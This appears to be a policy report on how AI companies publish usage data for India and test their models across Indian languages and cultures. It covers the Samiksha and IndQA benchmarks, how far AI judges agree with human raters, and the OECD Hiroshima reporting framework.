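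In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) added what it calls "economic primitives", basic measures such as how complex a task is, how much freedom the user gives the AI and whether it succeeds. Claude produces these measures by answering questions about anonymised conversations. Anthropic used them in the brief on India cited above. According to TelecomLive's *Anthropic reveals where India's AI users are* (2026), Anthropic released the brief on the sidelines of the summit, alongside the opening of its Bengaluru office. All the brief's data came from one week in November 2025, before the pledge.

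Anthropic found that software tasks made up 45.2 per cent of the Indian use it could match to occupational tasks, the highest share of any country. It attributed this to India's established technology workforce. The geography supports that explanation, with Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi together accounting for more than half of the country's use. Work made up 51.3 per cent of Indian conversations, compared with 46 per cent worldwide, and coursework another 20.9 per cent.

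OpenAI's 2025 study gave a broader picture of AI use because ChatGPT has far more casual users. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that about 10 per cent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and growth was faster in lower-income countries. Users asked for information in 49 per cent of messages, asked ChatGPT to do something in 40 per cent, and expressed thoughts or feelings in 11 per cent. About one in ten messages involved tutoring.

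Microsoft instead measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use any generative AI product. It starts with anonymised activity data from over a billion Windows devices, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). It then adjusts for other kinds of device, internet access and population. Its estimate for India in the second half of 2025 was 15.7 per cent, ahead of Pakistan at 10.3 and Bangladesh at 7.1, as DESIblitz's *India ranks below nations like El Salvador* reported. The method's great advantage is that it isn't limited to one company's chatbot. But in countries where most people go online by phone, the estimates must depend heavily on the adjustments. Some countries have too little data for their own estimate and receive a regional average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use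 generative AI* (2026).

### What companies have published since

OpenAI published first, on 20 February 2026, one day after the announcement. It launched Signals in India with *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026). The charts end in November 2025, so OpenAI must have prepared it before the pledge. About 35 per cent of Indian messages were about work, compared with around 30 per cent worldwide. People aged 18 to 24 sent just under half of all Indian messages, against about a third globally, and just under 60 per cent of Indian users had typically masculine names. Use of ChatGPT for coding was heaviest in Telangana, followed by Karnataka and Tamil Nadu.

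Work was the main use of ChatGPT in India until early 2025, when other uses overtook it. These figures are shares of a growing total, so the number of work messages could have increased while their share fell.

News coverage misreported some of these findings. OpenAI reported that its paying users in India used the data analysis tool about four times as much as the global median. The headline of Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026) applied that figure to all ChatGPT use in India. Paying users are likely to be richer and more technical than most Indian users, and far more so than most Indians.

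In April, OpenAI published more findings on India, this time on where its users live. Business Today (2026) reported that the ten largest cities had nearly half of the users but less than 10 per cent of the population, and that use was about three times as concentrated as in the United States, Britain, Brazil or Germany. Anthropic had found a similar concentration for a different product, using a different method, so the two findings together are stronger evidence than either would be alone.

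On 24 March, Anthropic published its first Economic Index after the pledge, but it had sampled the conversations between 5 and 12 February, before the announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and succeeded more often. Anthropic presented this as a learning curve. Learning may partly explain the pattern, but people who get good results are also more likely to keep using the product. In India, building websites was 1.9 times as common as worldwide, and help with CVs and job applications was 1.8 times as common. The second figure may interest an employment ministry more, but it does not distinguish young graduates from people who had lost their jobs or employees looking for better ones.

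Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), published in May, covers January to March. The share of the world's working-age population using AI rose from 16.3 to 17.8 per cent in the quarter, and the United Arab Emirates had the highest share at 70.1 per cent, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The average was 27.5 per cent in developed countries and 15.4 per cent in developing ones. That gap had widened by 1.5 percentage points since late 2025, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026).

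OpenAI seemed to find the opposite. Its *From asking to doing* (2026), published on 6 August, reported that the adoption gap was closing, with countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania catching up. The two companies covered different quarters and products, but both could be right even for the same period. If use rises from 5 to 10 per cent of people in one country and from 40 to 50 per cent in another, the gap grows from 35 to 40 percentage points, even though use doubles in the first country and grows by only a quarter in the second. OpenAI also relied partly on ranks, and a country can climb several places without getting closer to the leaders. A government that wants to know whether its people are falling behind should therefore ask for levels of use as well as ranks and growth rates.

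The August release still improved on February's. For the first time, OpenAI published country-by-country data on how people use ChatGPT, in files that anyone can download, and it ranked 144 countries by messages per person. People were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT carry out a task at work as outside it. OpenAI has continued to update the series, and its *Signals individual data* (2026), refreshed on 26 October, runs to September 2026.

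Anthropic made larger changes to its methods in June. Until then, each Economic Index had drawn on a seven-day sample. Anthropic (2026) now samples a small share of conversations continuously. A single week can mislead. On 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A new classifier also labels what each conversation produces. Explanations were the most common output, at 17 per cent of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15 per cent. Anthropic also linked the usage data to a survey for the first time, to compare how people used Claude with what they expected to happen to their jobs.

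In August, Anthropic described a trial in which it let outside researchers choose what to study. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They saw only grouped results, but Anthropic could not block findings for being inconvenient. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves.

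Anthropic has also studied particular groups of users. It says it examined about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people. On 5 November it released a study of 207,049 research sessions, in which data analysis was the most prominent activity, at 33.7 per cent. But the scientists it surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Even accurate usage data can therefore be a poor guide to what matters most in people's work.

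The table lists the main releases since the pledge with the data behind them.

| Published in 2026 | Company | Subject | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | OpenAI | ChatGPT in India | Monthly samples, July 2024 to November 2025 |
| 24 March | Anthropic | Economic Index | Conversations from 5 to 12 February |
| April | OpenAI, via Business Today | Where Indian users live | Figures for cities |
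| May | Microsoft | Share of people using AI | Adjusted device data, January to March |
| June | Anthropic | Economic Index and survey | Continuous samples and about 9,700 survey responses |
| 30 June | OpenAI | Growth by region and language | User activity from July 2023 to June 2026 |
| 6 August | OpenAI | Use by country | Messages up to June |
| August | Anthropic | Three outside studies | About 250,000 conversations each, April and May |
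| 26 October | OpenAI | Signals update | Samples up to September |
| 5 November | Anthropic, via EconoTimes | Use in research | 207,049 sessions |

The February and March releases used data from before the pledge. The later ones cover use after it, but the pledge probably did little to cause them, since they mostly continue series that the companies had already started. OpenAI had promised quarterly updates when it launched Signals, and Anthropic had been planning regular reports since the first Economic Index.

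### What the figures can show about jobs

Governments want usage data mainly as evidence about jobs and skills, the area where that evidence is weakest. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that Clio analyses conversations but not what people do afterwards.

Even the task a person uses Claude for is weak evidence of their occupation. Anthropic can tell that a conversation involves work that accountants usually do, but the user might be a shopkeeper. In its June survey, managers made up 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 per cent of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for many things other than managing.

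Estimates of saved time have a similar problem. According to Anthropic's India brief, users finished tasks in 14.8 minutes that would have taken 3.8 hours without AI, a 15-fold gain, compared with 12-fold worldwide. Nobody timed the work without AI, so the 3.8 hours is Claude's estimate. METR compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers and found that the two were correlated, but correlated estimates can still be consistently too high. The estimates also leave out any time spent checking the work later, and some users would never have attempted the task without AI.

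A faster task does not necessarily make a company more productive, either. Workers may use the saved time to do better work, do more work or take longer breaks, and their conversations with the AI look the same in each case. David Deming, the Harvard economist who worked on the ChatGPT study, was more cautious than Anthropic's brief. He said the study's results were "not a very good story for those predicting huge productivity gains" in Harvard Gazette's *ChatGPT usage appears 'more wholesome and practical' than researchers expected* (2025).

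The linked survey is a sensible response to these problems, and Anthropic introduced it by admitting that usage data "only carries so much information". Ten per cent of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year. Respondents worried more about junior colleagues, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing a job above 60 per cent. Fifty-seven per cent felt that AI had made their skills more valuable and 68 per cent felt that they were learning more, although Anthropic noted that such self-assessments cannot rule out a loss of skill.

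These answers describe expectations, and the respondents were an unusual group. About 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American employees, and only 12 per cent were women. Anthropic also removed infrequent users. The sample would mostly exclude people who had already lost work to AI and had no reason to pay for Claude or use it every week.

Each company also sees only its own customers, unless it has a source like Microsoft's Windows data. This probably explains part of the difference between the two main figures for India, where work made up 51.3 per cent of Claude conversations but about 35 per cent of ChatGPT messages. Claude is popular with programmers, while ChatGPT has many students and casual users. The companies also count differently, because Anthropic classifies whole conversations and has a separate category for coursework, while OpenAI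 classifies single messages as work or not. A long chat about cricket is one conversation for Anthropic but could be 30 messages for OpenAI. No official statistic for India should combine the two percentages or treat either one as the share of AI use that is for work.

The exclusions matter most for the uses that might affect employment. OpenAI leaves business accounts and its coding tool, Codex, out of its main series, and warns that the series probably understates business and technical use as a result. For example, a call centre that replaced half its staff with an automated system would not appear in these consumer figures. OpenAI has started a separate series for organisations. The main series also leaves out people under 18 and, according to OpenAI (2026), anyone who has opted out of having their data used for training.

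People also move between products. In the March Economic Index, Anthropic found that coding was shifting from its chatbot to automated systems that customers build on its models. A falling share of coding in the chatbot could therefore mean that programmers were using AI more heavily, but through those systems. A trend in a single product may reflect the company's range of products more than the economy. Anthropic now publishes figures for several of its products, which makes such shifts easier to notice.

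Finally, the company decides what to release. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged the commercial reason for withholding data, which is that competitors can learn about a company's customers from it. OpenAI, for instance, ranks countries by messages per person, but its map does not give the number of messages. The company also chooses which conclusions to draw, and a company that sells AI has an interest in favourable ones. In the India brief, Anthropic wrote that giving AI more autonomy "appears to be serving Indian users well". Its evidence was that Indian users delegate more and bring longer tasks, which does not show that they were better off.

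Anthropic said that companies' own analyses often answer the company's questions and not those of independent researchers. The best remedy so far is to let outside researchers choose the questions. Anthropic's trial of this approach was slow and expensive, partly because every set of results needed a privacy review. The researchers could not refine their questions on real Claude data, so they practised on a public collection of chats. Some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories later. Anthropic has not yet decided how far it can expand the programme.

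### Why partial figures can still help governments

The main argument for publishing usage data is that it can be available sooner than official surveys, which take time to design, carry out and publish. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, said at the launch of Signals that AI adoption was "moving faster than our ability to measure it". OpenAI's October update included data for September, so a ministry can see within weeks that a new use is spreading and add a question about it to its next survey.

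Partial data is also more useful for some decisions than for others. OpenAI argues that Signals can help governments because uneven adoption can show them where to invest, and growing use at work can guide spending on training. The first argument is more convincing. To decide where to offer AI courses, an Indian state needs a rough idea of which places and groups are behind, not a forecast of how many jobs AI will create or destroy. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic both suggest that people outside the big cities and the software industry are behind. Neither company can tell the state whether the obstacle is cost, language, poor internet access or a lack of interest, so the state would still have to ask people.

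Independent organisations have also supported this kind of disclosure. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with researchers and civil society groups, has long recommended collecting evidence on the effects of AI models after release. Its *Building Momentum*, written just after the summit, welcomed the use of real-world data to understand AI's impact, but credited this to the governments' Declaration rather than the companies' pledge. United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching arm, has also reused the published figures, summarising the 2025 ChatGPT study for its own readers.

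How far policymakers can rely on such figures depends on the decision. Tamkin and colleagues advised treating Clio's results as preliminary and checking them by other means before basing decisions on them. For a small training programme, a few phone calls to local colleges might be enough. A government that wanted to change its unemployment insurance because of AI would need employment records, wage data and a survey that includes people who have never used a chatbot.

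## Testing AI across languages and cultures

Usage figures tend to miss speakers of small languages, and so do the tests that developers run on their models. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, a survey by Microsoft Research India, found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark and that English has far more tests than other languages, according to a summary by Bhatia and colleagues. Many multilingual tests are also too general to show how a system would perform in a clinic or a court. If a language has only one benchmark, nobody can check its results against another, so a badly written test could go unnoticed.

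Under the evaluation pledge, companies promised to help fill gaps in testing AI across languages and cultures. How much a new test helps depends mostly on who writes the questions and who marks the answers.

### Why translated questions fall short

The cheapest way to get a Hindi test is to translate an English one. One advantage of translation is that every language gets the same questions. If a model scores 80 per cent in English and 60 in Hindi, either the model is worse in Hindi or the translation is flawed, and a bilingual reader can find out which.

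Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test of AI models across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Baek and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the teams translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested models in five categories of harm. They found that the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests can be weaker in languages other than English.

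A translated test covers the same subjects as the original. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West. A health test written for Americans may barely mention it, so a model could get full marks on the Hindi translation even if it couldn't advise a family in Lucknow where someone has the disease. Adding a few tuberculosis questions from an English textbook would only partly help, because a good answer also has to address local stigma and the care the family can actually get.

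People who start from Indian users' concerns come up with questions that a translator working from an American test would have no reason to write. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) includes sample questions from someone whose brother has tuberculosis and who wants to protect the rest of the household, someone with low blood pressure who wants to fast for the festival of Shivratri, and someone who has to get more iron without eating meat.

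Translating a test can also distort its questions. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "translationese", the stiff wording typical of translated text, and of small shifts in meaning. A model's score on translated questions might therefore overstate or understate how well it understands the way people really write.

Local exams are another cheap source of test questions. *BhashaBench V1* (2025) has 74,166 questions, 52,494 in English and 21,672 in Hindi, from Indian government and professional exams in farming, law, finance and Ayurveda, a traditional system of medicine. The questions deal with Indian institutions and come with official answers, which makes marking easy. They are less useful for testing a chatbot, because a farmer asking for help with a failing crop would not phrase the question as an examiner would.

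### Building a test from scratch

Samiksha (from a Sanskrit word for analysis or review) is an Indian AI test that starts from local questions. Karya, which pays people in rural and poor communities for digital work, built it with the Collective Intelligence Project, which tries to involve the public in decisions about AI, and Microsoft Research India, which supplied the methods. They began with a health trial between June and August 2025. The full version, which Bhat, Hamna and colleagues describe in *Samiksha*, has 23,785 questions on health, law, education and finance.

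Testing starts with choosing the languages. Samiksha's trial used Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and the full version has 11 languages, including Indian English. These are among the most widely spoken in the country, so even Samiksha leaves out the smallest ones. *IndicParam* (2025) comes closer to covering them, with more than 13,000 questions in 11 Indian languages that have little digital text. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answered 39.6 per cent of them correctly. For companies with users worldwide, the Frontier Model Forum suggests three levels: full testing for priority languages, basic testing for some others and a minimum safety check for the rest. Some ranking of this kind is probably unavoidable, although speakers of small languages would wait longest for anything beyond the minimum.

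The researchers then interviewed local experts from five civil society organisations for the trial and 14 for the full version. Several wanted chatbots to ask about the user's situation before giving advice. One objected to telling a woman whose family opposes her training course to simply ignore them. The organisations did not always agree. One favoured reassuring answers even if they were slightly misleading, while another wanted complete and accurate answers with references. So there may be no single "culturally appropriate" answer, even within one country and one subject.

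Bhatia and colleagues credit India's community health workers, known as ASHAs, with helping to create Samiksha, but the ASHAs' influence seems to have been mostly indirect. Hamna and colleagues interviewed directors, product heads and outreach staff, one of whom reported that ASHAs prefer short answers while patients prefer longer, more reassuring ones. The questions came from 15 paid workers recruited by Karya, all between 19 and 36, of whom 14 had studied at university. They knew the languages and probably many of the problems, but they were not typical of the rural families that a health chatbot might serve.

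Each worker wrote about 50 questions in their own language and adapted about 50 more from real chatbot records. The adapted questions were often worse, because a message from the middle of a conversation makes little sense alone. Some of the original questions were too close to the samples. For example, after seeing a sample question about snake bites, several workers wrote about rat bites. In the full version, language experts checked every question and rejected those that were too vague, too close to a sample or too much like a textbook.

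The next step is a scoring guide. In the full version, native speakers rate each answer from 1 to 3 on four points:

- content, which gets 3 for no problems, 2 for one problem and 1 for two or more
- language, scored in the same way
- trust, from "completely" (3) down to wanting an expert to check the answer (1)
- understanding of the local context, from complete (3) to none (1)

The overall score is the average of the four scores. If an answer misses one detail, has faultless grammar and shows a good grasp of local conditions, but the rater would trust it only after checking, it gets (2 + 3 + 2 + 3) ÷ 4 = 2.5. The average across models was 2.57.

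Raters without medical training found it hard to judge accuracy in the trial, so Bhat and colleagues switched to asking about trust. As a result, a confident, well-written answer with the wrong dose could score highly. Health answers need doctors or nurses as markers too. The researchers held workshops with 11 experts, who noticed things that ordinary users might miss. For example, a chatbot should not suggest yoga or home remedies alongside a visit to the doctor in urgent cases, because frightened people may try the remedy and put off the visit. But the workshops covered only a few questions, mostly in English.

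Finally, results need to be reported separately for each language, because an overall average would hide differences between them. In Assamese, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.73 points, against 0.17 in Kannada, so the choice of model matters much more to an Assamese speaker. The figures for single languages are less certain, though, because people rated only about 1,000 answers from each of nine models, or roughly 90 per language. Samiksha also has different questions and raters for each language, so a lower score in Tamil than in Hindi does not prove that a model's Tamil is worse. Ideally, a company would use translated questions to compare languages and local questions to check whether the answers are useful.

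### Dialects, mixed languages and leaked questions

A test labelled "Marathi" may cover only some Marathi speakers. Manu Chopra of Karya told Shaastra, IIT Madras's magazine, that an engineer may speak very differently from a farmer or a student, and that moving to another state changes how people talk. Even with thousands of recordings, a test that draws all its speakers from one city will miss failures that affect speakers from other places.

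Many Indians also switch languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-mixing. *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, gives the example of a woman who tells a chatbot, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safer but does not want to send him to jail. The chatbot replies in English, names the relevant law and tells her to complain to a protection officer or a magistrate. This answer is legally correct and might pass many tests. A better answer, based on advice from a helpline counsellor and legal organisations, uses her mixture of languages, gives her the number of a confidential women's helpline and explains that a court can order her husband not to harm her without sending him to jail.

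Mixed speech also makes it harder to test systems that turn speech into text. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. But an Indian speaker may say the English word "doctor" in a Hindi sentence, and a transcriber can write it in either Latin or Devanagari script, as Josh Talks (2026) points out. If the correct transcript of an eight-word sentence has "doctor" in one script and the system writes it in the other, the error rate is 12.5 per cent even though the system recognised every word. A fair test has to accept both spellings. Tests that use clean studio recordings, by contrast, overstate how well systems work for callers in noisy places.

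Some languages are also spoken in more than one country. Bhat and colleagues found models answering Bengali questions as if the user lived in Bangladesh. Someone who asked about paying an electricity bill online got the names of Bangladeshi payment services, which would not help a user in Kolkata. The models had no information about the user's location, so this was partly a fault of the test. A good chatbot would have asked where the user lived, but Samiksha scores single answers and cannot give much credit for such a question.

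Even a well-written test loses its value if its questions leak into a model's training data, because the model may repeat an answer it has seen instead of working one out. Developers can search for copied English text fairly easily, but the search can miss a translated question, which shares few words with the original. The Frontier Model Forum warns that most multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English ones, so a leak of the English version can affect all its translations. Public exam questions probably carry a similar risk.

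Test developers usually protect a test by keeping some questions private and replacing them regularly. Bhat and colleagues also chose mostly models they could run on their own computers, to avoid sending the questions to the companies. But a secret test does not help a small developer who wants to improve a Kannada model. Publishing a sample and keeping the rest private is a reasonable compromise, as long as the two sets are equally difficult.

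### When an AI judge marks the answers

Grading a model's answers takes far more work than collecting them. The 17 models tested in Samiksha produced about 385,000 answers, and people rated about 32,000 of them individually. For the full set, Bhat and colleagues used AI judges, which are language models that follow the same scoring guide as the human raters. AI judges are fast and cheap, but they can make errors that a single percentage doesn't show.

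Suppose an AI judge and a group of experts mark the same 200 answers in Telugu, with these invented results:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge passes | 130 | 40 | 170 |
| AI judge fails | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The judge and the experts agree on 150 answers, or 75 per cent, but most of this agreement could be due to chance. The judge passes 85 per cent of the answers and the experts pass 70 per cent. Two markers who passed answers at random in those proportions would agree on 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 64 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.75 − 0.64) ÷ (1 − 0.64), or about 0.31. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that passed every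 answer would agree with the experts 70 per cent of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

A company that published only the judge's results would report a pass rate of 85 per cent instead of 70. The judge also passes 40 of the 60 answers that the experts would fail. If the questions were about medicine, these errors would matter much more than the judge's overall agreement with the experts.

The company could use the sample to correct its figures. In the sample, the experts pass 130 of the 170 answers that the judge passes and 10 of the 30 that it fails. If the judge then passes 8,500 of another 10,000 answers, the experts would probably pass 6,500 of those and 500 of the other 1,500, a pass rate of 70 per cent. This works only if the new answers resemble the old ones. A correction for Telugu can't be assumed to hold for Assamese, and a new model may make mistakes that are harder for the judge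 to spot. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends checking AI judges separately in each language.

The AI judges in the Singapore-led test differed from human experts in several languages, with the largest gaps in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has a lot of digital text, so the problem is not limited to low-resource languages. In the Samiksha health trial, two AI judges gave almost every answer close to full marks, while people were stricter and noticed more missing information and factual errors. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlation between the judges' scores and people's was only about 0.13, but the correlation between the two judges' scores was about 0.40. Agreement between two AI judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

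The full version found a similar gap. Bhat and colleagues compared people's and AI judges' rankings of the models using Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of models in the same order. Tau was 0.27, meaning the rankings agreed on roughly 64 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The largest disagreement was over OpenAI's GPT-5, which the AI judges ranked first and people ranked last, with an average of 2.43. The researchers call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and suspect that the AI judges are biased towards certain patterns in its writing. People found its answers long and full of jargon, with little practical advice for India.

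The paradox may have as much to do with the scoring method as with AI judges. When people saw two answers side by side and picked the better one, they ranked GPT-5 second overall and first in Kannada and Telugu. Raters may find more faults in a long answer when they score it alone, but consider it more thorough when they see it next to a short one. The two methods also gave conflicting results on overall quality. Answers scored alone got high average marks, yet people rejected both answers in 23.8 per cent of comparisons and approved of both in only 0.6 per cent. A company could truthfully report that Indian users ranked GPT-5 second or that they ranked it last, so any published score needs a description of the method.

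Bhat and colleagues gave two of the AI judges examples in the same language and subject that pairs of human raters had scored identically. The judge based on Sarvam's model then agreed much more closely with people. Its tau rose by 80 per cent, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth in its ranking. The researchers still concluded that AI judges cannot replace people. They recommend using human ratings for overall quality and AI judges to search for specific kinds of error.

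They also argue that marking everything by hand would cost too much. This is less convincing for the largest signatories. Karya paid 20 rupees per rating in the trial, so one human rating for each of the 385,000 answers would cost less than 8 million rupees, or under $100,000, before training and supervision. That is very little for Google or Microsoft, though it is a lot for a civil society group. Finding enough qualified experts in each language would be harder.

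### What the signatories have tested

OpenAI released its main Indian test, IndQA, on 3 November 2025, more than three months before the pledge. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), the test has 2,278 questions on ten areas of Indian life, such as food, law, literature and sport. It covers 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The company worked with 261 Indian experts, among them a Tamil poet, a chess grandmaster and a professor who specialises in Odishan temples. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. An AI judge checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the share of points earned.

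OpenAI kept only questions that most of its best models had failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room for improvement but makes the scores hard to interpret. Parameter reported that GPT-5 scored below 40 per cent at launch, but that figure does not measure how well it answers ordinary Indian questions, because OpenAI had removed the ones its models could handle. The company also acknowledged that this filtering could disadvantage its own models against competitors', and that the scores, like Samiksha's, cannot be used to rank languages. The test is best for tracking a single company's progress, which is how OpenAI plans to use it.

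IndQA can show that a model has improved at Indian culture in general, but its results are less reliable when broken down by language and subject. It has about 190 questions per language on average. If each answer were simply marked right or wrong, a score near 40 per cent would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. For one subject in one language, such as law in Odia, there would be about 19 questions and a margin of about 22 points, so IndQA could hardly show that a model had improved there.

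Anthropic's project also began shortly before the pledge. When it opened its Bengaluru office on 16 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it was working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests in farming and law. Experts from Indian non-profits are helping, including Digital Green, which works in farming, and Adalat AI, which works on access to the courts. Anthropic intends to publish the tests so that others can use them. It acknowledged that AI models still perform better in English, and said it had spent six months improving its training data in ten Indian languages. Karya says the evaluation is under way. The partners know their fields but are not entirely independent. Adalat AI runs a national helpline for court users on Claude, with Anthropic's support.

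Microsoft has the longest research record. It says its researchers created a benchmark for mixed-language text in 2020. They later worked with Karya on Pariksha, a forerunner of Samiksha. *PARIKSHA* combined 90,000 human evaluations of 29 models in ten Indian languages. Other developers can learn from this work, but research on many companies' models does not necessarily change how Microsoft tests Copilot.

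Google has put more into data and shared tools. Google's *New milestones in our journey to build inclusive and helpful AI* reports nearly 21,500 hours of speech in 86 Indian languages from over 112,000 people, all available to other developers. Only 835 of those hours have transcripts, which are necessary for a speech test. Google also said that Gemini 2.5 uses far fewer tokens (the small pieces into which a model divides text) for Indian languages than Gemini 1.5 did. This makes the model cheaper to run but does not show that its answers are better. Google Cloud also supports Indic LLM-Arena, a public model ranking run by AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras. Members of the public judge the models' answers, including answers to questions that mix languages.

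Samiksha has the most detailed published scores for several signatories at once. The table shows how people and AI judges rated five of their models, according to Bhat and colleagues.

| Signatory | Model | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Last when rated alone, second in comparisons | First on both |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B | First in comparisons, best for language | Outside the top three |
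| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | In the top three in every subject when rated alone | Outside the top three |
| Cohere | Aya Expanse 32B | Last in comparisons | Last in comparisons |
| BharatGen | Param-1 2.9B | Left out because of inconsistent Hindi | Tested only in Hindi and English |

Cohere's result is harsh because its model officially supports only English and Hindi among the 11 languages. The AI judges rated it well in both. BharatGen's Param-1 was very small, and Param2 has since replaced it. Sarvam did better. In the health trial, people rated its 24-billion-parameter model well above Meta's Llama 3.1, which is about 17 times as large. This supports a suggestion by Bhatia and colleagues that companies consider smaller models for groups of related languages. A Qwen model from Alibaba, which is not a known signatory, received the highest human rating in the full version, 2.68 out of 3.

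All these models are now well behind the frontier, and Samiksha has no scores for Claude or Gemini. The results are useful as a baseline and a guide to what goes wrong, but an Indian hospital cannot use them to decide which model to buy at the end of 2026.

Outsiders have also tested the signatories' speech systems. Josh Talks, an Indian company, worked with AI4Bharat on Voice of India, a test with about 35,000 speakers of 15 languages from more than 1,200 districts. NCN reported that systems from OpenAI and Microsoft had trouble recognising how Indians actually speak. BharatGen used recordings of Maharashtra's dialects to build a tool meant to grade students' spoken English fairly. Because the tool tests students, not AI, it should not count towards the pledge unless BharatGen also publishes how accurately it grades speakers of each dialect.

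Nearly all the signatories' work therefore began before 19 February 2026. The pledge may still have helped keep that work going, and Anthropic's tests could become the pledge's first clear result if they are published before the Geneva summit. But companies should not get credit under the pledge for tests they had already finished.

### Who should do the testing

Bhatia and colleagues want groups independent of the companies to test models. They argue that developers' current policies give outside researchers little access and can expose them to legal threats. They want AI companies to promise, as software companies often do, not to sue people who look for security flaws in good faith. Some AI companies already give access to selected researchers, but a company that selects its own examiners can avoid the most critical ones.

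Bhatia and colleagues want companies that do their own testing to publish detailed results regularly and to tell the communities that helped what has changed as a result. This seems a modest request, because someone who spends a week explaining why a chatbot's advice is useless in Nagaland would reasonably want to know whether the advice has improved.

The companies' case for flexibility is strongest for tests of dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a test of whether a model can help with a biological attack may contain dangerous information, and that every translator and annotator who handles it increases the risk of a leak. Export rules may also limit who can read the questions. The languages that matter most for such tests depend on where attackers are likely to be, so a fixed list for every company would make little sense. A single compulsory benchmark would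 also become less reliable, even for ordinary uses, because developers would soon train their models to do well on it.

These arguments justify keeping questions secret and letting companies choose their methods, but they don't justify secret scores for everyday uses. Revealing that a chatbot gives poor advice on crop insurance in Kannada doesn't help anyone cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends publishing methods and overall results while keeping sensitive questions private. It also wants separate results for each language, along with how much the raters disagreed. The Forum and its critics are closer on this point than the argument over independence suggests. A company could choose its own Telugu test and still publish the score, the number of questions and how often Telugu-speaking experts agreed with the AI judge.

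Independence is harder to achieve, partly because the people with the necessary skills often need the companies' money. Microsoft employees helped to design and analyse Samiksha, which tested a Microsoft model, and Google supports AI4Bharat's rankings. These ties do not make the results wrong, and Samiksha's were unflattering to OpenAI, Microsoft's partner. But a test that could embarrass its sponsor needs funding the sponsor cannot withdraw. The civil society organisations behind Samiksha volunteered their time, although the researchers plan to pay them as the project grows.

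## How progress is to be reported and judged

The Hiroshima reporting framework, the only channel The Asia Group names for reporting progress on the pledges, mainly covers how organisations manage AI risks. A company can fill in the questionnaire properly and still tell readers almost nothing about who uses its chatbot or how well it handles Kannada.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in May 2023. By December its ministers had adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 voluntary actions such as identifying risks, reporting publicly and labelling AI-generated content. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, they promised to find a way to monitor who follows the code. They gave the job to the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, which tested a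 questionnaire that summer. The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a few days before the Paris summit.

The 25 reports in the first round came from large AI developers, Japanese telecoms companies, small consultancies from two countries and a Korean preparatory school. An organisation can file if its country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group), or has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. India qualifies, and the IT company Infosys, which is not a known signatory of the New Delhi commitments, has filed twice. But in January 2026 the rules still excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. These exclusions make the process less suitable for reporting on pledges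 about the Global South.

The original questionnaire in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections, covering risk evaluation, security, public documentation, internal governance, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society. It asks, for example, how a company tests a model before it leaves development and whether it rewards people who report flaws. No question asks for usage statistics or for test results by language. The closest are two open questions about research on the social and economic risks and benefits of AI, where a company could choose to describe a usage study.

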